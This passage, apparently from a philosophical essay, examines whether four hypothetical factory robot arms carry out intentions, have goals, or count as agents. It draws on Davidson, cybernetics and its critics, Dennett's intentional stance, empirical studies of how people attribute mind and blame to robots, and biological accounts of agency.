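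The coding error is different because the arm does what the code requires, but the code is wrong. Davidson discusses mistakes of this type, such as misreading a sign or getting a sum wrong. Nobody can make them intentionally, but they are still actions because a person makes them in the course of doing something else intentionally. So reversing the shift was the programmer's action, although she intended neither the reversal nor the crooked weld.

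In the case of the worn gear, nothing she did explains the miss. The code and the command were right, but half the movement was lost in the mechanism. A manager who decided to put off replacing the gear may be part of the explanation, since Davidson counts intentional omissions as actions. An inspector would find a 1.6 mm error, the same size as in the glare case but on the other side of the seam. The inspector could not tell from the bracket alone that one arm had followed the rule and the other had not.

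### The right result by the wrong route

The last weld in the table is good. The programmer wanted a weld on the seam and believed her program would produce it, and there would have been no weld without the program. Yet it seems wrong to credit the result to her plan. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which an intention leads to the intended result, but by a route so unlike the one the person had in mind that the success is an accident.

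Berkich adapts an example from Davidson. Smith wants to fly to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is actually bound for London, Ontario. A hijacker quietly diverts it to England. Smith's wish and his belief caused him to board, and he ends up where he meant to go, but only by luck. The phrase "in the right way" in the third condition is meant to exclude cases like this.

It is hard to say what the right way is for an intention to cause an action. Davidson once hoped for a full set of sufficient conditions for intentional action, but later concluded that nobody could define the freedom to act without using the notion of intention itself. Critics can fairly object that the causal account then fails to explain part of what it was meant to explain.

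Engineers can be a little more definite about a robot, because they can test whether the shift tracks the position of the bracket. If the glare was a single flash of sunlight, the next bracket with the same offset will get a shift of 1.6 mm and a bad weld, so the good weld was luck. But suppose a badly placed lamp adds 1.6 mm to every reading and the gear always loses 1.6 mm. Then bracket after bracket comes out well, and the good welds no longer seem to be luck. However, a bracket 4 mm out of place gives a reading of 5.6 mm, so the arm stops although the programmer wanted a weld, as it does for any true offset above 3.4 mm and up to 5 mm. The arm reliably hits the seam within a certain range, but it does not do what she planned.

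Suppose a technician discovers both faults, works out the range in which they cancel out, and leaves them alone because most brackets fall within it. From then on, the good welds carry out his intention in the way he expects, though the arm moves exactly as it did before. So studying the arm alone can't show whether its motion carries out someone's intention.

### When the people behind the robot disagree

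A real cell involves several people with different aims, unlike the single programmer in the example so far. Suppose the integrator chose the 5 mm limit because a larger shift could make the torch hit a clamp. The employer raises the limit to 8 mm to produce more brackets, and the operator welcomes the change because he has fewer stops to deal with. Then a bracket arrives 7 mm out of place, and the torch hits the clamp.

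Davidson's point about descriptions suggests that whose intention a motion reflects can depend on how the motion is described. The motion carries out the employer's intention when described as a way of keeping the line running. It is exactly what the integrator tried to prevent when described as a swing close to the clamp, and it carries out nobody's intention when described as a collision. A useful question therefore has to name a feature of the motion, and the answer is whoever chose that feature, whatever their reason.

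Perhaps the group has an intention together. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, sets fairly strict conditions for this. In a joint action, each person intentionally does a part in the belief that the others are doing theirs and for the sake of the same end, and all of them know this about one another. Having the same end is not enough. Two soldiers who each fire at a drone that either could destroy alone both aim to destroy it, but neither has that aim because the other does. Miller adds that joint actions in organisations form layers, so what one team does jointly counts as a single contribution to a larger joint action.

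An integrator and a process engineer who plan a cell with the employer would meet these conditions, but the maker's engineer, who knew nothing of this factory, would not. The joint action also does not cover everything the members do, since the integrator had no part in raising the limit. de Jong (2019) makes a similar point about automated cars in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*: the driver and the programmer both interact with the car, but they have different goals and are not on the same team.

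A robot's motion can still carry out its programmer's intention after she has left the firm or died. An intention can cause a motion that happens after the intention is gone, just as a poisoner can kill a victim who outlives him. But a dead programmer can't notice that the plant has switched from steel to aluminium. If a present-day engineer reads her program and decides to keep it, the motions carry out his intention as well. If nobody remembers the 5 mm rule, the arm's stops serve a purpose that no living person has in mind, even though everyone still wants the brackets.

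A programmer may also object to what her employer is making. Suppose the brackets are for missile launchers, which she thinks nobody should build, and she writes the program because she needs the wage. She and her employer both intend the torch to follow the seam, but only he intends the work to produce launchers. If she secretly set the limit at 1 mm to make the line stall, each needless stop would carry out her intention and frustrate his, even though he owns the arm and paid for the rule.

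### Tool, delegate or partner

The account so far treats the robot like a tool through which people carry out their intentions. Robots are also commonly compared to delegates and partners. A delegate carries out someone else's purpose by forming her own intentions, as the dispatcher did when she booked a haulier. Partners intend to do something together.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that automated cars and military robots act in a kind of partnership with people. He distinguishes agents by what they can do. A basic agent pursues goals using representations of its surroundings, and a principled agent does so within rules. A supervised and deferential agent also acts under an authority who can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can also understand criticism and either defend its conduct or change it. Nyholm thinks that automated cars have supervised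 agency, much like small children, but are not responsible agents.

For him, whether supervised agency is also collaborative depends on who starts the activity. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and watches to see that she does it properly, the two are collaborating, even if she does most of the raking. A car doesn't choose its destination, so it is like the child told to rake. By the same reasoning, Arm 2 would be collaborating with the people who run the cell, if it has goals and representations.

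Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that such machines have supervised agency but denies that they therefore act together with anyone. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, two people do something together only if each intends that they do it, each intends this partly because the other does, their plans fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. A car can do its job without meeting these conditions, as long as it aims at the destination and the passenger intends to use it to get home. Nyholm might reply that he means a hierarchy, not a partnership of equals. But Köhler notes that an extension of Bratman's account to people under orders still requires a shared activity, and adds conditions about authority. Other accounts are even less favourable to Nyholm. Margaret Gilbert's requires the parties to have obligations to each other, and John Searle's treats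 intentions of the form "we intend" as a basic biological phenomenon.

A defender of Nyholm could answer that Bratman's conditions are too strict, since a three-year-old can help to rake leaves without thinking about how everyone's plans fit together. That seems right about the child. But conditions loose enough to admit Arm 2 may also admit an ox pulling a plough, and then calling something "collaboration" would no longer imply that anyone shares an aim.

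Miller, too, denies that existing robots act jointly with people, but he thinks they can do something similar, which he calls a "joint doing". If two robots lift a piano onto a truck, each does its part to fulfil a function and adjusts to the other, but neither chose that function. A man and a robot can also lift the piano together, and then getting it onto the truck achieves the man's end and fulfils the robot's function. This describes the operator and Arm 2 rather well. He clamps the bracket, the arm welds it, and the finished bracket achieves his end and fulfils the arm's function.

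Miller concludes that robots are mere instruments, partly because they select only means, while people program their ultimate ends. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a conscript who loads a truck didn't choose the ends of the war either, and he is not a mere instrument. Miller could reply that the conscript has other ends of his own and might refuse, but then his argument depends on the robot having no ends of its own, not on who programmed its function. He also argues that robots have no beliefs or intentions at all, and he limits his claims to existing and near-future robots.

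Köhler also classes robots as instruments, but he doesn't rule out that they can be agents. People use dogs to find drugs and cattle to plough fields, and these animals are both instruments and simple agents. A police dog that chases a suspect serves its handler's purpose, and very likely it also wants to chase. If Arm 2 is a tool, then people use it for their own ends, but it would take a separate argument to show that it has no ends of its own.

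Arm 2 has too little discretion to count as a delegate. It fills in one number, and it has no rule for what to do if someone leaves a spanner across the seam. Nyholm remarks that when someone travels in an automated car, the traveller chooses the goal and the car company determines the means. If this counts as delegation, the traveller is delegating to the company rather than to the car.

Arm 4 looks more like one, because the operator's typed order is so vague. If the arm puts a bracket with a hairline crack in the tray for good ones, it makes sense to ask whether the operator wanted that. But there is no written rule for good brackets to compare the motion with, so no one can tell, as they could with the glare, that the arm correctly followed a faulty rule.

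## What could count as a robot's goals or motives

An operator watching Arm 4 sort brackets may say that it is trying to fill the blue tray. To the engineer who trained it, its goal is to move as the demonstrators did, and to the firm's accountant, its goal is to fill forty trays an hour. These people need not disagree, because "goal" can mean at least five things when applied to a machine, and an arm can have a goal in one sense but not in another.

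### Five things people call a goal

An *assigned purpose* is whatever people want a machine for. All four arms have one. It can change while the machine stays the same, so the way to find it is to ask the people. If the firm lends Arm 1 to a trade fair to weld scrap in front of visitors, the purpose of the welding becomes selling robots, though the arm still runs the same eight lines.

A *set point* is the value to which a feedback loop steers some measured quantity. One can test for a set point by disturbing the quantity and seeing whether the machine corrects it. If Arm 1's elbow should be at 40 degrees and the sensor in the joint reads 39.6, the controller turns the motor to shrink the difference, then reads the sensor again, repeating this many times a second. If a fitter leans on the arm, the motor pushes back. All four arms have loops like this in their joints.

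A *planner's goal* is a stored description of a result that the machine uses to choose between possible moves. A planner is software that computes where many candidate moves would lead, rejects those that end in a collision, and keeps searching until it finds a sequence that ends in the stored result. The test is to block the usual route, or change only the description, and see whether the machine finds different moves that suit the change. Arm 1 fails. It stores P1 as a target, but its controller computes one route by a fixed method, and the arm will hit a toolbox left in the way. Arm 2 passes if its software searches for a clear path to the bracket, and fails if it only shifts a taught path. We can't tell whether Arm 3 passes without studying its policy, which may contain nothing that represents a bracket clear of the bin. Arm 4 passes part of the test, since typing "red" instead of "blue"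 sends the brackets to a different tray. But it may have learned only to match certain sentences with certain movements, without comparing where different movements would lead.

A *training reward* is the number that training made as large as possible. One has to read the training program to find it, since it can't be seen by watching the arm. Arm 3 was trained with a reward, unlike Arms 1 and 2. Arm 4's training reduced the gap between the model's movements and the demonstrators', although engineers can add a round of trial and error afterwards. The reward explains how Arm 3 got its habits, but once engineers have frozen its policy, they can delete the reward and the arm will move exactly as before.

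Finally, a *stake* is something that matters to the machine itself, so that things can go well or badly for it and not just for its owner. A stake need not be selfish, since a nurse's patients matter to her. To test for a stake, we can ask who is worse off when the machine fails. If Arm 1 burns through a bracket, the firm loses some steel and the customer waits, but it is hard to say how the arm is worse off. The same seems true of Arms 2, 3 and 4. Rust may ruin a joint, but people call this damage because they want the joint to turn. Since a motive is something an agent wants or values, an arm with no stake in anything would have no motives, however many set points it had.

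### How the goals of one arm come apart

Suppose the engineers give Arm 3 a planner that moves each bracket from the bin to a stored position above a tray, while the learned policy still does the gripping. The firm wants the arm to put nine brackets a minute in the tray. In training, the arm gained one point for each bracket it lifted clear and lost five for each collision. The table shows the scores that four separate minutes of work would earn under that system, although the factory no longer scores the arm.

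| What happens in the minute | Firm's purpose met? | Joints at their set points? | Planner's goal reached? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten lifts and one light collision | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Seven careful lifts | No | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Nine lifts, after someone has moved the tray | No | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| No lifts, because a wrist sensor has slipped | No | Only by the sensor's reading | Only by the sensor's reading | 0 |

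Training favours seven careful lifts over ten quick ones with a collision, so Arm 3 has probably become careful, and the line runs short of brackets. After someone moves the tray, the arm drops every bracket on the floor, though it reaches the planner's goal each time. The arm's goal during that minute depends on which column of the table is meant. The table has no column for whether the arm has a stake in the outcome, and nobody needs one to predict what the arm will do.

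### Purpose as feedback

Anyone can check for a set point by pushing the arm and seeing whether it moves back, without asking what its makers wanted, so a set point could count as the arm's own goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the classic attempt to explain purpose in this way. "Teleology" means explanation by purposes. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

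"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) ignores what a thing is made of and looks only at how its output relates to its input. It calls active behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. Rosenblueth and colleagues denied that every machine is purposeful. People design roulette wheels to have no goal. A clock serves a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but someone can fire it at random. They argued that a target-seeking torpedo is different because its purpose is intrinsic to how it works.

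The torpedo uses negative feedback, in which signals from the goal reduce the error. Suppose a controller corrects the error in a robot's joint by *k* times its size at each step. The new error is then (1 − *k*) times the old one. With *k* = 0.5, an error of 0.4 degrees shrinks to 0.2 and then to 0.1. With *k* = 2.5, the same error makes the joint overshoot by 0.6 degrees, then swing back too far by 0.9, and the swings keep growing. The joint settles only if *k* is between 0 and 2.

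The paper describes the same failure in people. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to her mouth, but not which muscles to contract. In patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, the hand swings more and more as the glass approaches the mouth, until the water spills. The paper suggests that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement. It also argues that a single analysis of behaviour could cover machines and living things, even though they are very different inside.

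By this standard, Arm 1 is purposeful about its joint angles but not about the bracket, which sends it no signals. If Arm 2 takes one picture and then moves, it resembles the paper's snake, which strikes too fast for further signals from the frog to guide it. If the bracket is on a moving belt, Arm 2 must also predict where the bracket will be. When the belt runs at 200 millimetres a second and the gripper needs half a second to arrive, the arm must aim 100 millimetres ahead of where the camera saw the bracket. The paper's example of such prediction is a cat that runs to where the mouse will be. Arms 3 and 4 have continuous feedback if they keep watching as they move. But the classification does not depend on how a machine acquired its behaviour, so learning by itself does not make Arm 3 more purposeful than an arm whose programmer wrote every rule.

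### What the feedback account lets in

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the account failed at almost every step. The 1943 paper defines behaviour as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings. Taylor (1950) pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that a motionless object then "behaves" whenever things around it move, so an unplugged arm would behave each time a forklift drove past. A more careful definition could fix that. Taylor also worried that one can't pick out which end state of a machine is its goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes, and this is harder to answer. Each time Arm 1 finishes a weld, it has also warmed the fixture and used some wire, and only people's interest in brackets makes the weld look like the goal.

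Taylor also raised the problem of goals whose objects don't exist. A woman can hunt for a pin in a room that has none, so no signal from the pin can be guiding her. Similarly, Arm 3 may go on probing an empty bin. A defender of the feedback account could say that the goal is a description inside the machine, which can describe something that isn't there. That is a good answer, but it replaces the feedback account with something closer to a planner's goal, and an observer can no longer identify a thing's purpose just by watching how it responds to its surroundings.

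Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Richard Taylor strongly objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They insisted that purpose must be recognisable from the act, without speculation about the structure of the thing that acts. Taylor answered that a person doesn't have to watch her own behaviour to know her purpose. He preferred to explain purposeful behaviour by the desires and beliefs behind it, as Davidson later did with intentional action.

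Even where the goal exists, things that plainly have no purpose can show feedback-like behaviour. If Arm 1's motors are switched off and its brakes released, it will swing for a while and then hang still. If it is pushed from any side, it will settle in the same place. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau makes the point with pendulums and a marble in a bowl. The marble can reach the bottom from different starting points and adjusts when something pushes it off course, so it meets the conditions that defenders of the feedback account usually set for pursuing a goal.

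The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring, among other conditions, that independent variables govern the system. But a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature depends on both temperature and gravity, and it has no goal. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't help either, because a steel pendulum above a magnet has two. Nagel later required the balance between disturbance and correction to come from the way the system is put together. A steam engine with a speed governor meets this condition, since it loses the balance if the governor is disconnected. Bedau answers that the marble also stops returning to the centre if someone smashes the bowl.

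Another response is that a system has a goal only relative to people's interest in it. Bedau objects that undiscovered forms of life have goals although nobody takes an interest in them, and that caring where a marble ends up doesn't give the marble a goal. He attributes the problem to trying to define goals without mentioning value.

Machine faults give some support to his diagnosis. Suppose the sensor in Arm 3's wrist has slipped by two degrees. The joint now returns to the wrong angle whenever something pushes it away, so on the feedback account the wrong angle is its goal. The controller can't detect the error, because the sensor reading matches the set point. Calling the angle wrong requires a standard from outside the loop, and the obvious one is what the engineers wanted.

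### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas had already made value, or something like it, the centre of a critique of cybernetics in 1952. He accused its supporters of confusing serving a purpose with having one. Sachs (2023), in *Naturalized Teleology*, sets out his reasoning, which turns on the torpedo that had impressed the authors of the 1943 paper:

1. If a human pilot steers a torpedo, the purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo only serves it.
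2. If engineers replace the pilot with a regulator that connects sensors to the rudder, the regulator is one more mechanical part and has no purpose of its own.
3. Nothing in this exchange gives a purpose to the torpedo as a whole.
4. So the torpedo still only serves somebody else's purpose.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2, because a whole can have features that none of its parts have. A person can want food, for example, even though no single nerve cell does. Jonas therefore needed another reason to deny that this particular whole has a purpose. He argued that animals act because they need things, and that circular causation does not explain need, concern or interest. A living thing is partly independent of its surroundings but also depends on them to stay alive, a condition he called "needful freedom". A torpedo has no such condition to maintain, and it destroys itself when it succeeds.

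Even a factory robot that monitors its own condition doesn't maintain itself in anything like the way a body does. Suppose Arm 3 stops and signals for grease whenever a bearing runs hot. The rule keeps the arm running, much as thirst keeps an animal alive. But it is one rule that an engineer added, and if she deletes it, the rest of the arm goes on picking brackets as before until the bearing seizes. Jonas could also object that the arm's survival matters only to the firm, which will scrap it when a cheaper one comes along. That objection is weaker, because animals have real needs even though farmers slaughter them when it is profitable.

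Jonas also believed that science could never reveal the difference between living things and mere mechanisms, and that people recognise it only because they are alive themselves. Sachs accepts his criticism of cybernetics but rejects this claim, arguing that science can explain organisms' purposes by how they are organised. If Sachs is right, whether a robot arm has a stake in anything depends partly on how it is built. Biological accounts of agency are attempts to answer that question.

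*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a forum post, similarly separates a program from the goal behind it. It describes a robot that shoots a laser at whatever looks blue. A government department may have built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, but the post denies that the robot is minimising anything, because it will also shoot at a blue hologram. The goal belonged to the department. If someone puts a life-size photograph of a bracket on the belt, Arm 2 may also make a mistake and close its gripper on paper. Still, it is natural to say that the arm mistook the photograph for a bracket, and a person can make that mistake while still wanting a bracket. So the mistake alone doesn't show that the arm had no goal.

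### Dennett's three stances

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we can talk sensibly about a machine's beliefs and desires without first settling what matters to it. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) and *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its materials and the laws of physics to predict, for example, that a given current in the motor and friction in the gears will turn the elbow two degrees. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designers meant it to, so line 6 of the program will turn off the arc. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Its opponent can't follow the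 program through millions of steps, but she can often predict its move by working out which one is best.

Norman Malcolm's *The Conceivability of Mechanism* distinguishes explanation by mechanism from explanation by purpose. The first relies on a law that a body with a certain structure, in a certain state, makes a certain movement. The second relies on the principle that a creature with a goal does whatever it believes the goal requires. Malcolm held that the law is contingent, meaning that it could have been otherwise, and that the principle is not. If a woman never did what she thought her goal required, though nothing prevented her, we would doubt that it was her goal. But if a robot arm's planner finds a clear path and the arm doesn't take it, we look for a broken wire. Dennett's intentional stance is therefore reliable for a robot only as long as the robot works as designed.

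For Arm 1, the intentional stance leads to wrong and potentially dangerous predictions. An onlooker who assumes that the arm wants to weld brackets and can tell that the fixture is empty will expect it to wait, but it won't. A cleaner who assumes that the arm has noticed him may get hurt. The design stance gives the right prediction in both cases from eight lines of code.

Whether it is useful to attribute beliefs to Arm 2 depends on who is predicting its behaviour. The operator can't read the code, but he can work out that he should move the lamp by supposing that the arm "thinks the shadow is an edge". The programmer doesn't need to attribute beliefs to the arm, because she knows how the software finds edges and what the rule does with them.

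Nobody can read Arm 3's policy like that. An engineer can tell from its design that it will lift brackets, but not how it will deal with a new tangle. If she treats it as wanting the bracket out and having some grasp of where its fingers fit, she may correctly predict that it will nudge a bracket lying flat in a corner. A fair trial would compare this method with a simpler one, such as guessing that the arm will do whatever it does most often. Suppose that on a hundred new tangles, the simpler method is right 60 times and predicting from goals and beliefs is right 85 times. The stance then adds 25 correct predictions. If both methods are right 60 times, talk of what the arm wants is only a figure of speech.

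It is more natural to take the intentional stance towards Arm 4 than towards the others, because Arm 4 takes orders in words. The stance may predict the arm's behaviour well when the tray holds ordinary brackets but badly when it holds a coffee cup, because a person would know what the operator meant and the model may misinterpret the order. An engineer who relies on the stance needs to know roughly where it stops working.

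### Whether a useful description is a true one

One objection is that a description can give good predictions and still be false. Sailors can navigate by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth, but there is no such sphere. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a vast stored list of sensible conversations. A person who talked to it could predict its behaviour very well by assuming it was intelligent. But Block argued that it would not be, because intelligence also depends on what happens inside the machine.

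Dennett replied that the intentional stance works because it picks out patterns that are really there. He imagined Martians who know all of physics and can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as she phones in an order for shares. They would still miss something, because she could have placed the same order with different words and finger movements, with the same effect on the market. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he compared finding such patterns to compressing data. A pattern exists, whether or not anybody has noticed it, if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. He also denied that there is any fact about what something believes beyond its being reliably predictable from the intentional stance.

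He required the stance to predict things that one could not otherwise predict, so that the theory would not cover everything. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, but anyone can already predict that it will stay put. Arm 1 is much like the lectern, while Arm 3 is a better candidate for the stance. It may push one bracket against the left wall of the bin, turn another over against the right wall and drag a third free of its neighbours. These movements have little in common physically, but the description "it gets the bracket to where the fingers fit" covers all of them.

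That is a good reason to think the goal-like pattern in Arm 3's behaviour is real and not just the operator's interpretation. But the pattern doesn't determine what the goal is. The arm's behaviour may be organised around lifting brackets or around detecting a weight in the gripper, and it would look the same either way as long as the bin holds only brackets. Engineers could test which it is by hiding a lump of lead in the bin. Dennett would accept that sometimes no test can settle the question, and that there is then no fact about what the goal is. Someone who agrees with Block will want to examine what the policy computes internally.

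The reply also does not show that Arm 3 has a stake in what it does. Jonas could accept that the whole pattern exists and still ask why lifting brackets matters to the arm. Dennett would probably answer that mattering is a richer pattern of the same kind, which an arm with one narrow task barely shows. He also held that the meaning in human minds is ultimately no more original than the meaning in machines, which is part of the debate about derived agency.

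### How people explain what a robot does

Psychologists study whether people take the intentional stance towards robots. Much of their evidence comes from humanoids, because the experiments are often about social life. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* recommends humanoid robots as stand-ins for human partners, and notes that researchers must first find out whether people attribute mental states to the robots.

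*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi et al., 2019) introduces a questionnaire to measure whether people explain a robot's behaviour in terms of its mind or its machinery. Each of the 34 items shows three photographs of iCub, a childlike humanoid, doing something ordinary, above a slider with a mental description at one end and a mechanical one at the other. The answers of 106 people, collected online, leaned towards machinery on the whole, but a fair number leaned the other way. Whether iCub was alone or with other agents made no difference, and education did not predict the scores. The items measured something consistently (a reliability of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect). But participants rated which description fitted the pictures better, and someone can prefer "iCub wants the ball" without believing that iCub wants anything.

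People also differ a good deal in this tendency, so Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) ran two further studies, reported in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, to refine a version of the task that measures it in individuals. *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting* reports that repetitive behaviour also affects how intentional iCub seems. Industrial arms repeat the same movements all day, so results from a varied set of iCub's actions may not apply to them.

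Other experiments compare how people explain the behaviour of robots and humans. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (2017), Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke showed 90 participants images and descriptions of eight behaviours, performed either by a person or by a humanoid robot. The participants judged how intentional each behaviour was and how plausible seven types of explanation for it were. Their judgements were largely similar for the robot and the person, but differed systematically between the two when the explanation was a goal or a disposition. In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019), de Graaf and Malle asked people to explain behaviour in their own words. People used the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans, including reasons, but in different proportions.

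These results count against one reading of Ziff, since ordinary speakers don't seem to find talk of a robot's reasons contradictory. Ziff could answer that they aren't speaking literally, and an experiment that records only which words people choose can't rule that out. It is even less able to refute his view of robots themselves, because participants can't learn what is inside iCub from three photographs.

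Sauppé and Mutlu (2015), in *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings*, observed and interviewed people at three manufacturing sites that used Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot with a screen for a face. Workers related to Baxter as a social being. The intentional stance was useful to them because they relied on the robot's cues to understand what it was about to do, which helped them feel safe near it. But Baxter's designers gave it eyes that move, and a bare welding arm has no such cues. If a worker reads a glance into Arm 1, they will feel safer even though their risk of injury hasn't changed.

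### Whom people blame

In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) found that people who worked with a more autonomous robot gave it more of the credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and their fellow participants. When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed the other participants less, but they did not blame the robot any less.

In *Attributing Blame to Robots*, Furlough, Stokes and Gillan (2021) had participants read stories about human-robot teams that failed at a task, then divide the blame between the human, the robot and the circumstances. Humans generally got the most blame. Robots described as non-autonomous got almost as little as the circumstances, while those described as autonomous got almost as much as the humans.

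The participants in that study judged only stories, so their answers can't be evidence that any robot deserved blame. They show that people treat autonomy as a reason to blame a machine. If a firm's brochure calls Arm 3 "autonomous" and the arm injures someone, witnesses may blame the arm more and the engineers less than if the brochure had said "automatic". Yet all four arms have some autonomy in ISO's sense of the word.

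People may also blame a robot without thinking that it is an agent. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people treat social robots much as they treat puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. When a dummy insults an audience member, she may answer it back, but she knows the ventriloquist is responsible. Similarly, a guest can talk to a robot receptionist while holding the hotel responsible for what the robot tells her. On this view, someone who says that iCub wants the ball is describing the character the robot depicts, as she might say that Hamlet wants revenge.

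This explains how people can talk freely to robots and still switch them off without hesitation. It also fits the view that a machine's purposes are its makers', because every depiction has authors. But the comparison is weaker for robots that learn. Nobody chose Arm 3's nudge the way a ventriloquist chooses each line, and a guest may be unable to hold anyone to a remark that no one at the hotel wrote or approved. It also isn't clear whom a welding arm would depict. An operator who says that Arm 1 "wants the clamp shut" may be speaking as people do when they say a car doesn't want to start, without thinking of a character or an author.

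## What a robot would need to be an agent

Whether any of the four arms really is an agent depends on what agency requires, not on how people talk about robots. Philosophers disagree widely about those requirements. The strictest exclude every machine, and probably dogs and babies too, while the loosest may include a thermostat.

### Thinking "I shall do this"

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers cannot act. Berkich reproduces her argument:

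1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

Baker thought premise 1 was almost self-evident. Premise 2 relies on Castañeda's account of intention, in which intending to do something means being disposed to think, with approval, "I shall do it". Baker held that no name or description can replace the "I". For example, Oedipus could sensibly demand that somebody find the killer of Laius because he did not know that he was the killer. Similarly, Arm 2's controller may store the position of every machine in the cell, including "robot 2", without containing anything like the thought "that one is me".

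To support premise 3, Baker argued that a program can only transform separate items of input by rules, and that no amount of third-person information about oneself compels one to think of oneself as "I". Berkich points out that she needs the stronger premise that machines necessarily lack a first-person perspective, because she wanted to show that machines can't act, not just that none do yet. If she was right, no computer will ever lie, make a promise or even try to avoid a mistake, since all of these require intentions.

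Berkich disputes premise 2 without claiming that robots are conscious. He thinks it would be daft, at present, for a roboticist to say that there is something it is like to be her robot. His objection is that Davidson explained intention by an attitude and a belief that cause the act, without mentioning "I". Baker could reply that the belief is still about oneself, since an agent has to believe that she will do one thing by doing another. Berkich answers that something can have a belief about itself without thinking of itself as "I". If Arm 2's software represents that closing a certain gripper will lift the bracket, and the gripper happens to be Arm 2's, the software represents part of the arm without any self-consciousness.

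He adds that Baker's condition is too strict even for people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it would lose seconds he needs to escape a sabre-toothed tiger. But Castañeda requires only a disposition to think such thoughts, and the caveman can have that disposition while he climbs. Dogs and babies are a harder case for Baker, because they seem to act on purpose but probably never think "I shall".

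Baker later distinguished two first-person perspectives, so that infants and many animals could also count as agents. Only persons have the robust perspective, which includes a concept of oneself. Infants and many animals have a rudimentary one, and with it a minimal, unreflective agency. For example, a dog that wants its bone and remembers where it buried it will dig there, reasoning from its own point of view without needing a concept of itself.

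Berkich notes that Baker's idea of programming still stands in the way of a robot having minimal agency, because it implies that a machine has only the information its programmer supplied. He thinks this is too narrow, since machines gather information through sensors, and some programs develop by mutation and culling until they do a job in a way their makers may not understand. Mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity their destinations, but the rovers mapped the ground, compared routes for obstacles and slope, and picked one. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort", but concedes that somebody still has to show that computers can have attitudes and beliefs.

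If Arm 2 has a planner, it is much like the rovers. Berkich's reply means that Arm 2's lack of self-consciousness doesn't rule out intentions. But the arm only stores a target position, and calling that wanting requires a further argument.

### Keeping oneself in existence

A dog must eat to survive, so it is easier to believe that a dog wants food than that a robot wants anything. Biological accounts of agency start from this need. They don't require an agent to think, so a bacterium can qualify, but they do require a kind of organisation that ordinary machines lack.

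*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency. The first is individuality: the system itself must mark the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A person can group a desk, a pen and a lamp as a workplace, but the objects do nothing to create that boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a robot counts as one thing only because its parts are fastened together and people find the whole useful. Whether the welding torch is part of Arm 1 or an accessory depends on the observer. A living cell, by contrast, makes the membrane that encloses it. Not every boundary can depend on an observer, because each observer would then need another to draw theirs, and so on without end.

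An agent must also be a source of activity and not just undergo what happens to it, but it doesn't have to supply the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings, and that seems to be an action. So it doesn't matter much that a factory arm runs on mains electricity.

Finally, an agent must regulate its activity by its own norms. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes these as norms of viability "set by the system's own conditions of existence". For example, swimming towards a toxin is bad for a bacterium, whether or not anyone cares about bacteria, because the toxin would destroy it.

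Together, the conditions describe a system that helps keep itself going by regulating its exchanges with its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues think a very simple proto-cell could meet them, and they don't restrict agency to living things. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from self-sustaining proto-cells to human autonomy.

All four arms fail on individuality and norms, including Arm 4, which has the best claim to be an exception because its model learned from such varied material. According to the 2026 typology, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the conditions to current large language models in *Transforming Agency* and concluded that these models are not agents. Unlike a chatbot, Arm 4 has a body, but its work does nothing to keep that body in existence.

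### An arm that protects its motors

Many machines do protect themselves, though. Suppose the insulation in Arm 3's shoulder motor fails at 155 degrees, and the controller stops the arm at 130. The firm loses some brackets, but the stop saves the motor. The insulation fails at 155 degrees because of what it is made of, not because an engineer decided it would. So the limit of 130 looks like a norm that comes from the arm's own conditions of existence.

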